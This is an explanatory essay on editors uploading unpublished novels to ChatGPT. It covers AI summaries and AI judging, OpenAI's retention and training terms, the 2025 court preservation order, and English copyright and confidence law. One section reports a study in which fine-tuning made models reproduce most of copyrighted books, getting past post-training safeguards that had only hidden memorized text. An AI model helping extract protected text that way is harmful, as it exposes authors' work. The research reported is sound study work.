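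Editors who try ChatGPT on a book they know well may overestimate it. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 famous books that models wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. AI judges generally preferred the ones from the full text, but often preferred the ones from memory for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few others. ChatGPT's good summary of a classic may therefore depend heavily on the thousands of existing accounts of that book, and a debut novel on submission has none.

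### Comparison titles and reader's reports

Choosing comparison titles depends more on knowing published books than on understanding the manuscript, so it suits a language model. Mistakes are also easy to catch, because an editor can check in a minute whether a suggested book exists and how it sold. The more likely problem is dull suggestions, such as the three thrillers that everybody names. A chatbot may also miss last autumn's success because its training ended earlier. Nobody seems to have measured any of this.

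An editor can usually get these suggestions by giving ChatGPT a two-sentence description of a novel instead of the full manuscript. This reveals much less about the book, as long as the description leaves out the twist.

A reader's report is more demanding. *Ethics and the use of generative AI in professional editing* (Otmar, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compares a human editor's notes with ChatGPT's on the same draft of a literary short story. One of the researchers wrote the story and submitted it to a journal, whose editor rejected it with comments. The editor found the story's quotations about drowning "heavy-handed" because they created suspense that should have come from the narrator. The editor also couldn't see what decision any character faced.

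The researchers then gave the draft to the free version of ChatGPT with a short, polite request for suggestions. The response included praise for the story's "poetic quality" and a list of twelve improvements, such as describing the setting, saying what the daughter looks like, adding dialogue and breaking up long paragraphs. Most of these would suit almost any story, while the editor's comments were specific to this one.

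This example used one story, a minimal prompt and an early model, so it is mainly of historical interest. Current models write far more specific criticism, especially if the user tells them what to look for. An editor can still check a newer model's report the same way, by asking how much of it would fit another manuscript.

### Judging whether fiction is good

Much of the research on AI as a literary critic uses very short texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories by people on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2. An AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who had written which.

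| Average score | People, on human stories | People, on AI stories | AI judge, on human stories | AI judge, on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Literary value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The people saw little difference between the AI stories and the human ones. The AI judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and value. It also scored the human stories so high that an editor could hardly have used the scores. If forty submissions all score between 4.5 and 5 out of 5, the editor still has to read them to find the good one.

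Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the AI judge ranked the human stories in the same order as people did, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The judge scored 0.31 for the amount of detail in a story, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its surprise ranking was therefore useless as a guide to which stories surprised people.

The experiment exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each story had only about two human ratings, and an average of so few is unstable, so even an excellent judge would have matched it imperfectly. All but ten of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the website offered the stories in English and Italian. Gemini had translated the human stories, so some raters may have been judging its Italian rather than the author's English. Llama 3.3 was also well behind the leading models by 2026. Tutone and colleagues chose it partly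 because they had limited computing power, and say that other models may favour AI writing to a different degree.

Even a weaker version of this bias would be awkward for publishers that want to avoid another *Shy Girl*, because a chatbot sorting submissions by quality might rank machine-written ones higher. Detecting AI prose with software is a separate task with its own problems.

An AI judge's liking for AI prose may not be a mistake, however. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that ordinary readers often preferred AI text, even to Shakespeare, while literary experts consistently preferred professional writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers chose passages by specially trained models over those by expert writers. The passages were at most 450 words long, and the readers did not know which were AI-written.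 Publishers sell mostly to non-experts, so an AI judge that prefers AI prose might agree with some of their customers. But Llama's preference was much stronger than that of the people who rated the same stories, and none of these readers judged a whole book.

Researchers know more about how well AI judges academic papers than books, because they can compare its judgements of papers with journals' decisions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gave GPT-4o three sentences of instruction and had it score papers from two finance conferences. A paper whose score was one standard deviation higher was 44 percent more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. The prediction came from the model's assessment of whether the paper was correct and well explained. The study recommends leaving people to judge how much a paper contributes.

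A novel can't be correct in that sense, and clear explanation is a minor virtue in fiction. The study would leave people to decide whether the work adds anything, which is most of a commissioning editor's job.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested an AI editor that received each manuscript with two AI-written reviews and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the real ones 60.6 percent of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6 matched them just as often, so giving the AI editor the manuscript did not make its decisions more accurate.

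A fair test on novels would ask a model to choose among several hundred submissions that editors had already accepted or rejected. The accepted books would have to be still unpublished, because otherwise the model might pick them out from reviews in its training data rather than by judging the manuscripts. The testers would also need every author's permission to upload the work. Even then, editors' choices would be a poor standard for grading the model, because editors turn down future bestsellers and pay large advances for books that fail.

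### Storywise at Watkins Media

At least one British publisher has openly used AI on submissions. In June 2025 Publishers Weekly reported that Watkins Media, the parent company of Collective Ink, was using software from a startup called Storywise so that editors wouldn't lose good queries in crowded inboxes. People still decide what to publish, but Storywise claims its software can match manuscripts to individual editors' tastes, write synopses, suggest comparison titles and even offer critiques.

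Vicky Hartley, the deputy managing director, said Storywise helped the company to "reject fewer books at the wrong stage", meaning after several rounds of expensive human assessment. Presumably it now rejects more books early, before anyone has spent much time on them. People may make the final choice, but the software could have a good deal of influence over which books reach them. That depends on whether editors still open manuscripts that the software rates as a poor match. If they do, it changes only the order in which they read submissions.

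Hartley also said that the books that got through suited the publisher better and were more likely to lead to a contract. Publishers Weekly gives no figures for this, and Hartley was a customer who had chosen the product. A higher success rate could mean that the software finds good books tired editors would have missed. The rate would also rise if the software discarded every doubtful manuscript, including a few an editor would have loved. Watkins could find out by having somebody read a random sample of the manuscripts the software marked down.

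### What editors gain and lose

The best argument for assisted reading is that many submissions get hardly any reading now. A novel that has sat unopened for three months might benefit if a chatbot's summary made an editor curious. Agents would also welcome quicker replies, since a quick rejection lets them move on to the next editor. Jane Friedman observes that most editors wish they had assistance, though not necessarily from AI, and that sales, marketing and publicity staff can't read every book their company handles. Those staff could use summaries for the books they wouldn't have read anyway.

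In *It's Getting Harder to Spot AI in Contemporary Publishing*, Kreizman accepts that editors are overworked but blames publishers for cutting staff and relying on technology in place of human expertise. Kreizman wants editors who have to spot AI prose to have more time with each book. The same argument applies to submissions. If one editor is doing the work of three, a chatbot may clear the backlog without making the editor better at choosing books, and it may give management a reason not to hire two more editors.

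Agents could reasonably ask what a quick reply is worth if nobody has read the book. A summary is likely to make a slow, strange novel sound as if nothing happens in it, and an editor known for liking such novels may be the only person in London who would buy it. The summary loses the author's voice most of all, because it retells the story in the chatbot's words. ChatGPT may also miss a novel's originality, because it has little to compare with a book unlike any successful one.

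The authors who complained to WIRED were objecting to marketing copy, not to the use of AI to read submissions. The A.V. Club also mentions revisions that didn't entirely make sense, which some authors suspected AI had produced. That is closer to Wise's complaint, because a chatbot can hardly revise a passage without being given it, but the authors were guessing at the cause.

The most serious objection inside a publishing house is that the company could offer an advance for a book that nobody at the acquisitions meeting has read. Some of the people there won't have finished the manuscript and rely on the editor to tell them what it is like, but the editor may have relied on ChatGPT. The editor also has to persuade sceptical colleagues and perhaps champion the book for two years until publication, which is difficult to do from a summary, whether ChatGPT or another person wrote it.

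An editor can avoid much of this by reading the novel before using the chatbot. The editor can then correct a draft summary in a few minutes and add the opinions that colleagues need. But an editor who first learns a thriller's ending from ChatGPT can no longer tell whether it works, because the ending can surprise a reader only once.

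## What happens to an uploaded manuscript

When an editor uploads a novel to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives a copy and normally keeps it until the editor deletes it. If the editor uses a personal account with the usual settings, OpenAI may also train future models on the text. Neither step makes the novel public, though Bruce Barcott warned in his newsletter that uploading a book amounts to publishing it. A stranger is very unlikely to get the book out of ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have measured the risk for an unpublished manuscript.

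OpenAI revises its terms often. In August 2026, it updated the privacy policy that covers Britain. Google and Anthropic set their own terms for Gemini and Claude, so an editor who switches chatbots is subject to different terms.

### Upload and storage

The editor's computer sends the file to OpenAI's servers, where software extracts the text. The model processes some or all of the text along with the editor's question and writes a summary. ChatGPT saves the exchange in the editor's chat history. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, the Mac app also stores uploaded files in the cloud, not on the computer.

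Processing a novel doesn't change the model. A model's learning is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which OpenAI sets during training and which stay fixed while people use the model. The novel is in the model's context window only for that conversation, so the next user's conversation starts without it. According to OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload*, only the user who uploaded a file can see the content ChatGPT takes from it. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from one chat to another, but only for the same user.

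ChatGPT may hold more than one copy of an uploaded manuscript. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it can save an uploaded file separately, in a section called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that file. An editor who deletes only the conversation may therefore leave the whole manuscript stored there. A file in a ChatGPT project, which several people can share, stays until someone deletes the file or the project, or a company's retention policy removes it.

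OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers "in the US and around the world". It may also send portions of that content to providers for safety work or for data annotation, in which people label text. These providers have to keep the material confidential.

### Who can read it

OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and contractors to look at content from personal accounts to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who has asked for support, handle a legal matter or improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI logs this access. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which fairly describes a manuscript sent in confidence.

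People upload so many files that an OpenAI employee is unlikely to see any particular novel. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, which also covers Britain, the company monitors submissions for misuse and may keep content it has banned even after the user deletes it. Dark fiction may therefore run a slightly higher risk. A novel about a poisoner could conceivably trigger a check, though software that can summarize a novel can usually tell that it is fiction.

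OpenAI also uses past chats to choose advertisements for people on its free and cheapest plans, if they consent. It doesn't share the conversations with advertisers.

On a company account, the publisher's administrators can see what an editor has uploaded. This shouldn't trouble the author much, because the publisher already has the manuscript, but the editor may mind more.

### Training and the opt-out

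Training on the manuscript happens later, if at all. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes several stages, including preparing the data, pre-training the model on it, and post-training, in which the company adjusts how the model behaves.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and it may also use uploaded files. Because it may not use every upload, an author whose novel went into such an account can't tell whether a model was trained on it. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, which might remove the author's address from the title page but would leave the story.

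The opt-out applies to new conversations. An editor who uploaded ten novels in March and opted out in April would have no assurance that the opt-out covered them.

Editors can also easily turn off the wrong setting. Barcott advised readers of AI Humanist to disable a chatbot's "memory feature", in a passage about stopping it from absorbing their material. But ChatGPT has separate controls for memory and training, in different parts of the settings menu, so an editor who turned off only memory would still be letting OpenAI train on manuscripts. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats and deletes them automatically, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

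Company accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Enterprise, or from ChatGPT Business, the version for smaller firms, unless the customer agrees. Enterprise customers also control how long OpenAI keeps their data, but OpenAI doesn't promise that control to a small publisher on the Business plan.

| | Personal account, training allowed | Personal account, opted out | ChatGPT Enterprise |
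|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI store the file? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May OpenAI train on it? | Yes | No, if the editor opted out before the conversation | Not by default |
| How long does it stay? | Until the editor deletes it | Until the editor deletes it | Until the editor deletes it or the publisher's retention policy removes it |
| Who else may see it? | OpenAI staff and contractors, for four reasons | OpenAI staff and contractors, for three reasons | The publisher's administrators, and OpenAI as the contract allows |

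Opting out of model training does not affect storage. Unless the editor clears the chat history, a complete copy of the novel can stay on OpenAI's servers for years, even after another publisher has released the book.

### Deletion

When an editor deletes a chat, it disappears from their screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company can keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already "de-identified" the material and separated it from the user's account. OpenAI says this last exception applies to users who allow it to train on their chats.

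De-identifying a file protects the editor far more than the author, because it removes the link to the person who uploaded the file but leaves the text of the unpublished novel. Once OpenAI has separated a copy from the editor's account, deleting the chat won't remove that copy. Deletion also doesn't undo any training that has already happened, since there is no simple way to remove one book from a model's weights.

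A publisher with an Enterprise account sets its own retention period. According to OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory, the minimum is 90 days. Some files that ChatGPT doesn't save to the Library can expire after 48 hours. When a Library file expires, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to another 30 days. A novel uploaded to a company account can therefore be kept longer than one an editor deletes from a personal account the same afternoon. The company account's advantages are that OpenAI doesn't train on the novel by default and that the publisher knows where it is.

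### The 2025 court order

For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep many chats that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other newspapers had also sued. The newspapers wanted records showing how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025 Wang instead asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

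According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve deleted chats covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now called Business), but not Enterprise. A small publisher could therefore have paid for a company plan that didn't use its data for training and still have had its deleted chats preserved.

On a strict reading, "output" means what ChatGPT wrote, which would include a plot summary but perhaps not the manuscript itself. OpenAI described its obligation more broadly, as keeping "consumer ChatGPT and API content" (software developers use the API to access OpenAI's models).

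OpenAI challenged the order and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein accepted that some users might want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The two sides later agreed to end the obligation, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it from 26 September, except for accounts linked to a list of websites, mostly small news sites. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already set aside, but not chats from Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. In October 2025 OpenAI said that a small legal and security team kept the remaining data secure and could use it only to meet legal obligations.

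The order therefore doesn't affect a manuscript uploaded around the London Book Fair in March 2026. It does show that an editor who says "I've deleted it" may honestly believe it and still be mistaken. For example, an American editor who deleted a novel from a personal account in June 2025 couldn't remove anything the order covered.

The newspapers also wanted to examine chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, which OpenAI had picked at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded company accounts. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists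 the safeguards Wang relied on: OpenAI would de-identify the chats, a protective order would restrict their use, and 20 million was a small part of the tens of billions that existed.

Some of those chats may well contain manuscripts. If the sample was drawn from 20 billion chats, each had a one in a thousand chance of selection. An editor who had put 30 novels into 30 separate chats, and deleted none of the chats, would have had about a 3 percent chance that at least one was in the sample. The newspapers' lawyers would have to keep any manuscript they found confidential, and presumably have no interest in unpublished novels.

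Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. In July the news organizations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of ChatGPT's outputs and already had a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations for internal use (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

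If the database existed as alleged, it is an example of a copy that can survive when a user deletes a chat. By early November the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI's training was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Two uploads among twelve editors

Suppose an agent emails a novel to twelve editors at twelve publishers. One uploads it to a personal ChatGPT account that allows training, and another uploads it to ChatGPT Enterprise at work. The other ten don't use a chatbot. A month later, the two editors who uploaded it delete their chats and any separately saved files, and OpenAI's 30-day deletion period then passes.

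| Who might hold the text | On the day of the uploads | After the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The author and the agent | Yes | Yes |
| All twelve publishers, and the companies that run their email | Yes | Yes, unless somebody deletes the copies |
| OpenAI and its providers, from the personal account | Yes | No, except copies for security or legal reasons, or a de-identified copy |
| OpenAI and its providers, from the Enterprise account | Yes | No, except copies for security or legal reasons |
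| A later OpenAI model | No | Possibly traces, from the personal account |
| Other ChatGPT users | No | No, unless a later model memorizes the text and reproduces it |

OpenAI at first holds two copies of the same novel, under two sets of terms. Even if it then deletes everything, at least twelve publishers still have the book, so an agent can't get a manuscript back just by making editors clear their chat histories.

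Many people never delete anything. If neither editor in the example did, the Enterprise copy would stay until the publisher's retention policy removed it, and the personal copy would stay indefinitely. The editor with the personal account would also keep it after changing jobs. The former employer could then truthfully tell the agent that it had deleted every copy it knew of, while the editor still had the novel in an old chat.

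### Whether uploading a book publishes it

Barcott wrote in AI Humanist, "Whatever you prompt in a chatbot, you publish via that chatbot." He argued that the model stores whatever people enter, and that whatever is in the model "can and will be extracted".

The first part confuses the model with the company's file storage. OpenAI stores the novel, but the model learns nothing from it unless OpenAI later uses it for training. Even then, the model could reproduce passages only if it had memorized them, and models don't memorize most of their training text. Someone would also have to get the model to output those passages. Barcott treats all of this as the inevitable result of an upload.

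A manuscript can leak even if it is never used to train a model. A thief might guess the editor's password or break into OpenAI's systems, or the editor might send the wrong person a link to the conversation. Near the end of his post, Barcott mentions hacks, lawsuits and leaked court documents, which are much better reasons for caution than his claim about memorization. They also fit Wise's complaint about security. But email carries the same risks, and emailing a novel isn't considered publishing it.

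### The March 2026 study

Barcott's main evidence was a study by researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia that had appeared a few days before his post. He wrote that they had made chatbots "cough up" 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books by "fine-tuning their prompts". The researchers had instead fine-tuned the models, which changes their weights by training them further on chosen examples. An editor doesn't change a model's weights by rewording a prompt or asking ChatGPT for a summary.

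In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They trained the models further on other books, then measured how much of the test books the models could reproduce from scene descriptions. In one experiment, training only on Haruki Murakami's novels enabled the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

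The study's main measure combines the results of 100 attempts at each excerpt and counts a word as recalled if it falls within a run of at least five words that match the book. Before the extra training, GPT-4o scored an average of 7.4 percent and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the three models averaged 35 percent on books by authors whose other work they had just trained on, and 49 percent on books by different authors. The 85 to 90 percent that Barcott quotes is roughly the top of the range. The longest passage the models reproduced was more than 460 words.

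A high score doesn't mean that a reader could get most of the book in order. In the tests on different authors, about three-quarters of the recalled words came from runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6 percent came from runs of 50 or more. The best results were much more alarming:

| Book | Model | Share of the book in matching runs of 5 or more words | Share in matching runs of 50 or more words |
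|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |

Getting more than two-thirds of *Coraline* out of a model in long, exact passages is close to having the book. The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 assurance to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

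Barcott was also right that safeguards can fail. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Liu and colleagues could test Llama 3.1 405B at several stages of training. The original version scored as high as 92 percent. After Meta trained it to behave as an assistant, it scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. The researchers' extra training raised that to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent, so Meta's training had hidden most of the memorized text without removing it.

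### Famous books and a single upload

An unpublished novel is very different from *Twilight*. All the test books came out before the models' training ended, and 80 of the 81 are in at least one of two large pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. Popular books are also quoted all over the internet. Liu and colleagues found that the models tended to recall books better if they had more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). They take this as a sign that online exposure increases memorization.

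The extra training seems to have brought out text the models already held. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels made the models reproduce *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as training on Murakami did. Training on simple machine-written stories, which the models were unlikely to have seen before, had hardly any effect. Extra training would therefore not bring out the text of an editor's upload if the model had never learned from it.

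Repetition matters because a model usually memorizes a text better the more often it appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues cite 2022 work that found this and also found that larger models memorize more. They also cite two more recent studies of published books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 50 books on 17 models whose weights anyone can download, and found that some models had memorized entire books almost word for word. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered book text from commercial models without training them further, so Barcott's fear doesn't depend entirely on the method of the March study. But they had to start with some of the book's own words, which a stranger wouldn't have for an unpublished novel.

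A novel on submission might enter the training data once or twice, or not at all. It could enter more often if several editors uploaded it, or if the agent revised it after the first rejections and sent it to twelve more editors. The revised copies would differ slightly from the earlier ones, and researchers have begun to study how such near-duplicates affect memorization (e.g., Shilov et al., 2026). Even ten copies would be far fewer than a bestseller has, although the number needed for memorization may depend on the model and on how OpenAI removes duplicates.

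None of these results measures the risk from a single upload. Goodreads ratings measure popularity, not how many copies of a book were in a model's training data, and the study didn't include any unpublished books. Researchers could test the risk more directly with invented novels. They could upload each one to a different number of accounts that allow training, wait for new models and check whether they reproduce any of the text. If none did, the researchers still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had trained on the novels.

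A person would normally have to know that a novel existed before trying to get it out of a chatbot. An accidental leak is barely possible, in which someone using ChatGPT to write a similar story might get a few of the author's sentences without recognizing them. The models in the March study often reproduced a different part of a book from the one described, as GPT-4o did in 40 percent of its passages of more than 20 words. But only a model trained after the upload could reproduce the manuscript, and the auction would probably be over by the time that model reached the public.

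### The mathematicians and Codex

The fear that an AI company might profit from somebody's unpublished work led to a public dispute in mathematics in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The results they announced included a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

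Shortly afterwards OpenAI published a complete proof found by an unreleased model. According to 凤凰网's *AI攻克数学难题，纽约大学教授质疑OpenAI“截胡”其研究成果* (2026), Buckmaster said that OpenAI first prompted the model only after hearing of the pair's progress. The Chinese news site noted that a model trained on Buckmaster's Codex sessions could in theory have reproduced the work.

OpenAI told Australia's ABC "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected its model, through training or otherwise. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posted the statement on the social network Mastodon, asked why it covered only two months. That is a fair question, since the denial leaves open whether anything typed earlier affected the model.

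Buckmaster's own account suggests a simpler explanation, however. People at OpenAI could have heard that an approach was working and put their model onto the problem without seeing any Codex sessions. The company generated 300 billion output tokens in a week of mathematical research, which would have cost about $22.5 million at its public prices. Something similar happens in publishing, where news of a promising novel often spreads before the manuscript does.

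Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarizes a report in *Science* on a similar dispute involving Anthropic. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, had shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced the discovery of an enzyme system like those the biologist's group had studied for years. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Neither Buckmaster nor Rodríguez Mestre claimed to be able to prove their suspicions.

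The *Science* report also raised the possibility that a company could analyse many conversations together and learn which problems were close to being solved, without reproducing anyone's text. This risk matters more for a nonfiction proposal, whose idea may be worth taking by itself, than for a novel, whose value is mostly in the writing.

Both researchers knew what they had given the chatbots and could ask the companies about it. But a novelist whose editor uploads a manuscript to a personal account usually doesn't know about the upload, and so has no reason to ask.

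## Whether uploading a submission breaks the law

A British editor who uploads a whole unpublished novel to a personal ChatGPT account without permission probably infringes the author's copyright and breaches a duty of confidence. But no court in Britain or the United States appears to have decided a case like this, and an author who sued would struggle to show a loss large enough to justify the legal costs.

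Two American statements differ on how clearly uploading a manuscript breaks the law. Bruce Barcott wrote in AI Humanist that editors who feed manuscripts to ChatGPT "are breaking copyright law". About two weeks later, the Authors Guild (2026) wrote that uploading a work without permission "may constitute a violation of the author's copyright or right of privacy". Neither statement mentions breach of confidence, which may be an author's best claim in England.

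English law offers four possible claims:

| Claim | Who could sue | What they must prove | Harm they could show | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | The copyright owner, normally the author | The editor copied the book, or a substantial part of it, without permission | A lost or smaller sale, or an unpaid fee for permission | Sending the manuscript implied permission |
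| Breach of confidence | The person entitled to the confidence, normally the author | The editor received a secret text in confidence and passed it on without authority | Loss of control over the text, or a lost sale | The AI company had to keep the text secret, like the publisher's email provider |
| Breach of data protection law | Any living person the file identifies | The publisher mishandled their personal data and harmed them | Distress or financial loss | The publisher had a legitimate reason to use the data |
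| Misuse of private information | Anyone whose private life the file describes | They could reasonably expect privacy, and it outweighs the publisher's interests | Distress | No person read the text, and the AI company kept it secret |

### Copying the novel

Under Britain's main copyright statute, the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, copying a book includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", and even a transient copy counts. Anyone who copies a work without the owner's licence, or authorizes somebody else to, is liable for infringement, even an editor who meant no harm.

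Reading a work does not infringe copyright, even if the copy is pirated, as Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), a case about online news monitoring. An editor can therefore discuss a submission with colleagues, or describe it to ChatGPT in two sentences, without infringing copyright. A short plot summary from the chatbot that doesn't copy the manuscript's wording is unlikely to infringe either. Uploading the manuscript is the problem because it puts a complete copy on OpenAI's servers.

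The British statute covers only acts in the United Kingdom, and OpenAI may store the file on servers in America. The editor's own computer also makes copies while sending the file, but they may last only seconds. The author might have to rely on American copyright law for the copy on those servers. An English court can hear a claim under American law against a defendant based in England, as the Supreme Court decided in 2011 in a dispute over *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets.

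The agents who complained about uploads normally can't sue over the copying because they don't own the copyright. The author could sue the editor, the publisher or both. An employer is generally liable for what its staff do in the course of their jobs, which for an editor includes reading submissions.

### The permission that comes with a submission

An agent who emails a novel to an editor must be allowing some copying, because the editor can't open the file without copying it. The agent also expects the editor to save it and send it to colleagues. Lawyers call this unspoken permission an implied licence. According to Mysoor, who wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject, an implied licence can arise when neither the owner's express licence nor a statutory exception covers what someone has done.

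Courts interpret these licences narrowly. SCL's *Copyright* describes the case of Mr Grisbrook, a freelance photographer who supplied pictures to the publisher of the *Daily Mirror* between 1982 and 1997. The Court of Appeal found that the publisher could infringe his copyright by using the pictures in an archive, because an implied licence covers only the uses both sides had in mind when it arose.

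For a novel that an agent sent out in 2021, that probably settles the matter, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. By March 2026 the agent may well have known that some editors used chatbots, but that doesn't mean the agent agreed to it.

The publisher's best argument is that a summary helps it decide whether to buy the novel, which is why the agent sent the manuscript. But editors made these decisions for decades without giving manuscripts to AI companies, so the upload is hardly necessary. If the personal account allows training, OpenAI may also use the novel for its own business, which is unrelated to the submission.

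The publisher could also argue that uploading had become an accepted custom, and Gordon Wise's claim that it was "widely adopted" would support that argument. But a custom binds agents only if they know about it and accept it, and Wise was objecting to something editors apparently did without agents' knowledge. An agent can largely prevent the argument by writing in the covering email that nobody may put the manuscript into an AI tool.

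Mondaq's *IPEC judge refuses to strike out ITN's implied licence and fair dealing* describes the closest case on whether custom can give permission to use someone's work. A journalist at ITN, the British news company, approached a poet about an article. The poet sent a poem, and ITN published all of it. ITN argued that custom and practice gave it permission. According to Casemine, the poet argued that silence couldn't amount to a licence. Judge Hacon had serious doubts about ITN's defence but declined to reject it without a trial. An editor's upload is much less public than ITN's article, but the poet at least knew that a journalist might want to publish something.

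A publisher has a stronger defense if the editor used a company account. The author already expects the manuscript to pass through the publisher's email and storage providers, and an enterprise AI tool that doesn't train on the text resembles those services. A court might still distinguish between storing a novel and having software assess it.

### Temporary copies and fair dealing

If the author gave no permission, the publisher needs an exception in the statute. One exception covers temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process, serve a lawful use and have no economic significance of their own. It allows people to browse the web without infringing copyright when their computers briefly store a page.

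The UK Supreme Court drew on European rulings that software must delete such a copy automatically once the process no longer needs it. An emailed news report didn't qualify, because it stayed on the customer's computer until the customer chose to delete it. For the same reason, a novel in an editor's ChatGPT history doesn't qualify either.

ChatGPT's temporary chats come closer, but OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days, far longer than it takes to write a summary. A service that erased the novel as soon as it finished the summary would have a more plausible defence, although nobody has tested this in court either.

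Fair dealing, the British counterpart of American fair use, covers only certain purposes. An editor choosing books for a publisher can't rely on the exception for research and private study, because the research must be non-commercial. The University of Southampton tells its library users that private study excludes anything done "directly or indirectly for a commercial purpose".

The exceptions for criticism, review and quotation apply only if the work "has been made available to the public". An unpublished novel therefore has more protection here than a published one, even though a reader's report may look like criticism or review. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* disregards any unauthorized release, so an editor who leaked the manuscript couldn't use the leak to bring it within the exceptions.

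UK copyright law also has an exception for text and data mining, which means analysing text by computer. According to Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), the exception requires lawful access to the work and a non-commercial research purpose. The editor has lawful access to the manuscript but is not using it for non-commercial research.

Even for a permitted purpose, the dealing has to be fair. The University of Nottingham's *Exceptions to UK Copyright law* describes the test as how a fair-minded and honest person would have treated the work, copying no more than necessary. An editor who uploads all 100,000 words to get a few comparison titles would probably fail it. In the love poem case, ITN could at least argue that its publicity might have increased sales, but a private upload gives the author no publicity.

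Barcott's claim is therefore probably right in Britain when an editor uploads a manuscript through a personal account without permission. His reasoning is weaker than his conclusion, because he compares the upload to posting chapters on Facebook, which would show them to strangers, and does not consider implied permission. The Guild's "may" is more accurate for AI tools in general, because its sentence also covers company systems, where the publisher has a better argument.

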